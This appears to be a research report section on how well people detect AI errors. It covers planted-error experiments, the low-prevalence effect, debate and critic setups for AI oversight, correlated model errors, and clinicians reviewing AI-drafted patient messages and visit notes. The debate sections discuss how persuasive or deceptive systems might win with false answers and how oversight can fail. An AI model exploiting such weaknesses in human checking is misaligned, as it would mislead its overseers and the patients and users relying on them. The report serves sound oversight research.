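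The same model produced both the answers and the scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such models are often overconfident when wrong. A reader can use a low score to decide what to check, but a high score is no evidence that a claim is true. The diagram may have helped people decide when to search. Those who saw it searched the web on 34% of questions when the response was wrong and on 16% when it was right, though they searched less overall than people who saw no display.

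### Advisers with an organization behind them

People may be less inclined to check a chatbot's answers when it belongs to an airline, a hospital or their employer, because they take it to speak for the organization. Blanchard and colleagues found very little evidence on this. Most of the 18 studies they reviewed used search tools, quizzes or simulated advice instead of a real organization's chatbot. Nearly all measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured whether people doubted or checked those answers first.

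The most common safeguard, a general warning that AI can make mistakes, had weak and mixed effects. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard ChatGPT warning and found that it did not change how the students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues tested three safeguards with 400 participants: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its conclusion. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. They became warier of all advice, which raises both *d* and *f* in the formula.

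In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This matches what Irons and colleagues found with passages and AI explanations. Telling people where a system tends to fail also seems useful, since Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

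Liu and colleagues planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The people who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task properly, and some accepted false information even after visibly hesitating over it.

A more accurate model also does not guarantee better decisions. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and gave some of them a chatbot to use. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. This was partly because people and chatbots communicated poorly, so the result does not measure how often people detect wrong answers. It is still a reason not to judge an AI adviser by the model's test scores.

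### Making the reasoning easier to inspect

Some answers, such as worked solutions to math problems, contain everything a reader needs to check them. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can test each step against the question. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 US undergraduates ten solutions to school-level problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong operation or a bad unit conversion. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

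One group read the solution as ordinary text. The other groups could move through it step by step as highlighted text, simplified computer code or a diagram of connected steps. These formats used matching colors for the same quantity.

| | Ordinary text | Highlighted steps | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
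| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences between the interactive formats were not significant, and neither was any difference in time between two formats. (The paper prints an identical test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time, so at least some of those overall tests are probably misprints.)

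The verdict scores should be interpreted cautiously, because a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The study also provides little evidence about how often the interactive formats led students to reject correct work, because each student saw only one correct solution. Students' ability to identify the wrong step is better evidence, since it is much harder to do by guessing. The diagram group scored 19 percentage points higher than the text group on this measure.

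These formats helped, whereas the AI explanation in the CSIRO experiment did harm. A likely reason is that the students could compare the solution with the original problem, while the CSIRO participants had only the model's description of the article. That would also limit how much a diagram can help with a claim whose evidence lies elsewhere, since laying out the reasoning clearly won't reveal that a number in the first step is invented.

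### When errors are rare

The CSIRO, medical and math experiments used planted or selected errors at rates of 30%, 50% and 90%, which would make most products unusable. Many current systems are wrong far less often on everyday questions. The small model in the CSIRO experiment made no errors until the researchers asked for some. The participants were also lay people with little at stake, and professionals may check differently, as studies of doctors' detection rates can show.

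If only 5% of answers were wrong and people kept the detection rates in the CSIRO figures, the residual error rate would be about 1.5% with the whole article, 1.2% with passages and 3.1% with the AI explanation. Rejecting right answers would become the bigger problem, as the passages group would reject about 15 right answers for every 4 wrong ones.

But detection rates may fall as errors become rarer. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

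In 1,000 images, those rates mean 35 missed targets at the highest frequency, 16 at the middle one and 3 at the lowest. Misses became only about 12 times rarer from the highest frequency to the lowest, while targets became 50 times rarer. If the same thing happens with AI output, a more accurate system would still leave fewer errors after checking, but people would catch a smaller share of the errors it made.

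The effect seems to have several causes. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets become more reluctant to report one, decide sooner that there is nothing to find, and look at fewer objects before deciding. Trained people show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cases to a breast-screening practice's normal work, and the radiologists missed more cancers there than in a test session where cancers were common.

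However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Looking up one figure in an article may be similarly easy. A person who has the article open at the right paragraph will probably notice that 53% is not 35%, however rare such errors are. Rarity seems more likely to affect whether people open the article at all.

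*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports the closest test with machine output. Participants examined images in which a mock AI model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong thing. After seeing many correct boxes, they apparently stopped looking carefully at what was inside.

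Evidence from written work is less direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI-written computer code by 400 programmers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. This looks like habituation, but the study did not vary how often the code was wrong, so it can't show that rarer errors caused the change.

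Checking less as errors become rarer can also be perfectly sensible. In Lijo's mathematical model, a checker weighs minutes spent checking against the cost of an error that escapes. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *k* the average minutes needed to find an error that is there, *c* the minutes an escaped error costs later, and *R* the minutes needed to repair one found in time. Checking is worthwhile only when *q* is above the threshold

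*q*\* = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

and above the threshold the best time to spend is *k* ln(*q*/*q*\*), where ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the share of faulty drafts falls from 30% to 3%, the ideal checker cuts checking from about 18 minutes to 6. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% in both cases, because the checker has taken the whole benefit of the better AI system as saved time.

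Problems arise when people think errors are rarer than they are. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, by having it check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. A human checker with the same false belief might behave differently, but has at least as strong an incentive to save effort.

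Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay organizations need to offer to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI systems become more reliable. Members of the public get no pay for checking a chatbot, and if it is usually right, most of their checks will seem like wasted effort.

No published experiment seems to have varied a chatbot's error rate while members of the public checked its answers against a source. Until one does, the CSIRO detection rates are best treated as a measure of how well people can detect errors when they know errors are likely and the evidence is one click away.

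Research on visual search offers one possible remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, though this also made them report more targets that weren't there. An organization could try the same with AI answers by occasionally giving its checkers batches with planted errors and telling them afterward what they missed. It could also use the batches to measure what share of errors its checkers catch, at least for the kinds it planted.

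## Giving the checker an argument against the claim

People who hear only the case for an answer tend to accept it. In the CSIRO experiment, people who read a model's defense of its own answers rejected only about 41% of the wrong ones. Even repeated bad advice may not stop people from trusting an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they weren't told the right answers afterward, an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them in 48% of conversations, and one that was always right did no better, at 38%. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%, but chatbot users rarely get feedback that quickly.

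In organized challenge, an AI system argues against a claim, as opposing counsel does in court. The system can write reasons for and against the claim, list the faults in an answer, or debate a second system in front of a human judge.

### Reasons for and against

In the simplest version, a program retrieves passages about the claim, and a model writes one paragraph arguing that the claim is true and another arguing that it is false. Neither paragraph is a reply to the other. The person reads them side by side and decides whether the claim is true.

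Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this on 80 people recruited online, 16 for each kind of help. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose authors had written them to fool readers. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations, which gave a verdict and the reasons for it, were right about 78% of the claims. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether that verdict was right:

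| | No help | Wikipedia passages | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's verdict wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, seeing arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points compared with seeing one. When ChatGPT was right, seeing both sides lowered accuracy by 14 points. At those rates, adding the opposing argument improves overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is wrong more than 40% of the time (14 / (14 + 21)). If ChatGPT were wrong 5% of the time, the opposing argument would cause about 13 new mistakes for each one it prevented. People were also no more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the plain passages.

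One of the false claims was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. The supporting paragraph repeated that he ranks third, and the opposing one gave his true rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. A reader with only these two paragraphs has no way to tell which one is wrong, and some participants chose the wrong one.

### A critic that lists faults

A critic reads a finished answer, copies out each part that seems faulty, and writes a comment explaining the problem. A person then tests each comment and keeps, edits or deletes it.

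In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built an LLM critic for computer code at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record them, so the researchers knew which faults a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained the critic to write the kind the contractors preferred.

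The critic model tested by McAleese and colleagues caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were downgraded as much. The comparison slightly favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the result still suggests that many faults remained in answers a person had approved.

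### A debate over a passage

In a debate, the organizers give two systems the same question and assign each a different answer. Both write an opening argument at the same time, then each reads the other's argument and writes a reply. There are usually three rounds in all, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveler that a ferry company will refund a Saver ticket canceled two days before departure. The company's terms (invented for this example) contain this passage:

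> Passengers who cancel at least 24 hours before departure receive a full refund. Saver tickets may be exchanged but are not refundable.

The debaters can read the terms, but the judge can't. The debater defending the chatbot's answer quotes the first sentence. A program finds those exact words in the terms and marks the quotation as verified. A judge who heard nothing more would probably believe the chatbot.

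The opposing debater quotes the second sentence, which the program also verifies. In the next round, the chatbot's defender claims an exception and quotes "Saver passengers who cancel two days ahead may claim a refund". The program can't find those words in the terms and marks the quotation as unverified. The judge can now reject the chatbot's answer without reading the terms or deciding which debater writes better.

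The program only checks wording, so it passed a genuine sentence that was misleading on its own. The judge needed an opponent to supply the sentence that followed it. If the opponent had missed that sentence, the judge would probably have got the answer wrong.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a quotation checker of this kind. Their judges, 21 people who had passed a training and screening phase, chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and answers, 78% with a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer in half the cases, and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Khan and colleagues read the debates that judges had got wrong and found that the most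 common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

An earlier experiment with stories also found that debate depends on debaters who can find the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. With AI debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for a single adviser). The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and often repeated the same quotations.

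### Newer experiments with human judges

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 used factual claims about the world instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were skeptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded early research. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people fact-checked sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users.

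| | Judges | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | One adviser, wrong about half the time | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 across five conditions | One adviser, assigned either answer | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |
| Jain and colleagues | About 72 per condition | No AI help | 69.3% | No significant difference |

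Rahman and colleagues break down the single-adviser results by whether the adviser was right. With their subgroups combined, a right adviser raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, and a wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges with mainstream views who had started with the right answer did worst, with only 39.5% still holding it after a wrong adviser argued against them.

These figures can be turned into detection rates. With one adviser, judges rejected 37% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. A debate has no first answer to accept or reject, but suppose a chatbot had already given one of the two answers and the judges had then decided as they did. With 70% accuracy they would have rejected about 70% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The report's formula then gives the following for 1,000 claims of which 100 are wrong:

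| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted | 63 | 30 |
| Right claims rejected | 145 | 269 |
| Accepted claims that are wrong | 7.7% | 4.5% |

Debate halves the number of wrong claims that judges accept, but it also leads them to reject 124 more right ones. It is more accurate overall only when more than about 30% of the claims are wrong, and in this experiment about half of the advisers' answers were wrong. A judge who knew that the chatbot was usually right could demand a stronger case before rejecting an answer, and would then accept more right answers but also more wrong ones.

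The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less solid than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the single-adviser group. It finished about nine points ahead, but the percentages imply that each group had fewer than 100 judges, so chance could easily produce a lead of that size. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but its judges still reached only 57.6% accuracy on questions where guessing would give 50%.

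Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same debate seemed to help more. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models mostly brought no significant gain, and some of the models became less accurate.

Jain and colleagues used the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least sure of its verdict. It judged 60.5% of them correctly. In the debate condition, people saw two AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, and neither responded to the other. The debate didn't help people when the fact-checker's own verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored it. Showing only the search results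 and selected quotations worked better, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Debate probably helped less here because people could search the web themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges got every quotation from the debaters. The lack of replies may also matter, since nobody pointed out which of the two fact-checks had misread a source. For readers who can open the source, these results favor showing the relevant passage over presenting an argument about it.

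### Can a persuasive system win with a false answer?

A persuasive argument can mislead even careful judges. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers arguing for true answers had little advantage over those arguing for false ones, except with people who were already very confident. Those advisers had no opponent, but adding one does not remove the problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that in detective-story debates, persuasive styles of argument moved the verdicts of 369 judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

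Supporters of debate reply that persuasive skill helps the truthful side more. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Selecting more persuasive arguments improved debaters' defense of right answers more than their defense of wrong ones, so the judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Rahman and colleagues' results with human judges were similar. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

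This reply depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Their debaters were also trained in ways that tend to make models honest, so the result may not hold for a system that has learned to deceive. Checking quotations also can't settle a claim such as "fatigue is the main cause of medication errors", where the dispute is about what the evidence shows.

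### Can a critic cause people to reject true claims?

A critic whose job is to find faults may report some that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The critic invented bugs and made trivial complaints far more often than human reviewers did.

How often an AI checker raises a false objection depends on the kind of fault it reports. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, none with deliberately inserted errors, and had a panel judge every fault they reported. For most systems, the panel found fewer than 10% of the reports clearly false. But for the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical errors reported in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of the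 general problems they reported.

The remedy is to verify the critic's comments too. When contractors worked from the critic's list, they often deleted comments, and the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone while including fewer invented ones. This works if the person can test the comment, for example by running the code. Someone who can't may just become warier of everything. Two-sided explanations seem to have had this effect on Si and colleagues' participants, whose accuracy fell on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly.

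### What if both models share the error?

A second model is a weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two closely related models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same developer or were more accurate, so better models may not solve the problem.

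Choosing models from different companies helps only partly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

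Debate partly solves this problem because the organizers assign the positions. A model that would have given the wrong answer still has to look for evidence for the right one if that is its side. A critic isn't assigned an answer, so it may report no fault if it shares the misconception. Khan et al., Rahman et al. and Carro et al. all found that debate helped human judges when the same model argued both sides. But one of the two options in their experiments was always right. Outside an experiment, somebody has to think of the right answer first, or at least make the debate about whether the chatbot's claim is true.

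Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, but disagreement can be a useful reason to check the source. On 98.4% of the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so some model was right on nearly every question that the majority got wrong. Majority voting discarded those correct answers, but a person who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed could have found them.

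## Clinicians signing AI-drafted messages and visit notes

Doctors and nurses now sign AI-written text in their ordinary work, usually without anyone arguing against what it says. They know far more medicine than the lay people who checked answers in the CSIRO experiment, and they often know the patient. But hospitals introduced the drafts to save clinicians time, and checking them carefully uses up some of the time saved.

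### From draft to signature

In the United States, patients can usually write to their care team through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volumes jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high. Several large health systems now have a language model draft the replies. The clinician opens the patient's message, finds the draft below it, edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch, and signs off by sending the reply.

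For visits, clinicians can use an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, describe the steps:

1. A microphone records the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, sometimes using the patient's existing record.
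4. The clinician reviews the draft and approves it.
5. The approved note goes into the patient's electronic record.

Speech recognition and summarizing go wrong in different ways. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives cardiologists' first-hand examples from a Dutch-language scribe. It turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". Anyone who reads such a note will notice these errors. The same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. No cardiologist had given that advice, but it looks like ordinary medical advice.

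A clinician checking a message draft can read the patient's own words and medical record. The evidence for a visit note is harder to access. Clinicians can rely on their memory, or on the recording and transcript if the product keeps them. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, which helps protect privacy but also removes the only complete record of the conversation.

### Doctors replying to messages with planted errors

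Biro and colleagues published a simulation in 2025 that tested how well doctors catch errors in message drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* both summarize it. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Among the 18 were four drafts with errors:

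- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In each of the four flawed drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. On average, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem in the reply about the child.

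Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, depending on the draft, sent the flawed reply unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least another 20% edited the draft but left the error in place. At least 13 doctors missed even the misspelled drug name, which a proofreader might be expected to catch.

The doctors caught about 33% of the planted errors, which appeared in 22% of the drafts. If the doctors made no new mistakes, about 15% of the replies they sent still contained a planted error.

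Afterward, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% said they were safe to use. Like the participants in the CSIRO experiment, the doctors seem not to have noticed how much they had missed. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made them less vigilant. In a real clinic, bad drafts may be rarer than four in 18, and the low-prevalence effect could lead doctors to miss a larger share of them.

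The experiment was small, with 20 doctors and four errors, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the child's condition when writing unaided.

Clinicians in working hospitals are also freer to ignore a draft, and they usually do. Clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts in the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, and in one of those pilots they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a larger study of more than 55,000 messages, in which clinicians used the drafts about 20% of the time. If clinicians tend to discard the drafts that contain errors, fewer errors reach patients than the simulation suggests, but usage figures do not show whether they do.

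In another study from the same review, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Newer models may well do better, but at that rate a hospital's tired clinicians would have many dangerous drafts to catch.

### What it costs to edit a draft

A draft saves no effort if the clinician has to rewrite it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much clinicians would need to rewrite AI drafts. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, trained small models on about 144,000 of them, and tested drafts on 700 messages in three sets.

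Their method compares each draft with a reply that a clinician actually wrote. A separate model goes through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looks for matching content in the draft. This gives two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall, *R*, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already supplies. The researchers combine them as

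edit score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and read the result as the share of editing that the draft saves, on the assumption that adding text and deleting it cost the same effort.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. A clinician would have had to delete about 80% of a typical draft and then write more than half of the reply. The best small model the researchers trained scored 0.25.

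These scores are low, but a reply written by one clinician also scored only 0.24 when it was treated as a draft for another. Doctors answer the same message differently, and a sentence that one of them would delete is not necessarily wrong. The score therefore measures how closely a draft matches a particular clinician's habits, and is a poor guide to how many false claims it contains.

In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the unadapted small models did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI-drafted reply was that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician asked if there was any chance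 she was pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the draft's statement about the drug was true could have approved it.

The Dartmouth researchers counted edits and did not time anyone, though Dartmouth's headline is about time. The hospital was also not using their models for live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if the physician edits less than 30% of it. By the study's measure, even the best drafts need far more editing than that.

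Studies that measured time have mixed results. Hu and colleagues describe a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. NYU Tandon reports that drafts improved response times by 7%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* concludes that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts and that objective time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

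### How often draft visit notes are wrong

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, looking for four kinds of error and scoring each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

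| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Rated serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real detail misreported or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained at least one serious error. One gave the wrong medication dose, another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Omissions were the most common error, but fabrications were more likely to be serious. In one of the milder errors, a scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

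The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts. They were rating notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterward, and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rate was probably higher. They had also volunteered to try the software, and the products have changed since 2024.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined more recent drafts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. AI models then proposed thousands of possible errors, and 5,898 remained after filtering out the less important ones. Two models from different developers tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 of the alleged errors were left. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed samples of those and upheld 32 of 33.

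By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Excluding invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided, the share of notes with an error was 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues also tested how the strictness of the review affected the result. A model instructed to refute alleged errors wherever possible upheld 9.3% of them, while the same model upheld 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error. The similarity between their 31.3% and the 32% of drafts that the Davis physicians faulted is therefore probably a coincidence. A hospital can't compare two vendors' error rates unless the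 same standard was used for both.

### What clinicians change before signing

By comparing drafts with signed notes, researchers can see what clinicians do about such errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, took 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They grouped 1,804 changes to individual words or phrases into 713 edits and recorded what each edit affected. An edit can count in several rows of this table:

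| What the edit touched | Share of the 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Orders, tests or procedures | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Swapping everyday and technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Clinicians mostly changed the medical content, and the most common wording change was much less frequent. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a sensible twice-daily dose of the epilepsy drug. Others corrected a patient's name, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or replaced "due to" with "likely due to".

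Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results show what clinicians change but not what they miss. This sample therefore can't show whether clinicians verify their notes thoroughly. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose, there is no edit to count. Medication could account for 27.3% of clinicians' edits whether they corrected nine wrong doses in ten or only one in ten.

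Not every edit was a correction. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a useful detail to a statement that may already have been true. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were accurate, because they had only the drafts and the edited versions, without a recording.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit. Seventeen mentioned protecting the record's accuracy. One common problem was that the AI scribe confused the people in the room, for instance by recording a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. More clinicians mentioned billing and legal requirements (25) and making the note more professional or quicker to read (26). These are legitimate reasons to edit, but such edits use the same few minutes clinicians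 have to check the facts.

The clinicians also complained that scribes overstate conclusions, presenting a diagnosis as settled when the doctor said "possibly". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that where clinicians replaced parts of drafts, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. Recognizing an overstated diagnosis requires medical judgment, so an expert signatory is useful here. Some clinicians also wanted the legal protection that a phrase such as "low suspicion for lupus" gives them if the diagnosis turns out differently.

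In the Davis pilot, 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures had no edits. The median note had 9% of its words changed, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor the share of unedited notes to spot declining vigilance. This would reveal a doctor who has suddenly stopped editing, but it wouldn't distinguish a doctor who carefully read a good draft from one who didn't read it. A doctor who only changes commas would also look diligent.

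Surveys suggest similar variation in Britain. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 general practitioners who were using AI scribes in August 2025. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Nobody verified these answers, as with the public's accounts of checking chatbots.

### Why omissions escape review

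In a small audit in Seoul, doctors did much better than in Biro's simulation, at least with one kind of error. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted discharge notes for 50 emergency cases from the written records. The audit found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors separately edited the draft that contained it, and all but the least experienced removed the invented procedures.

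A detection rate of five in six is encouraging, but it rests on a single error. That fabrication was also relatively easy to catch because it appeared in the text, so a doctor who read about a splint could check whether the record mentioned one.

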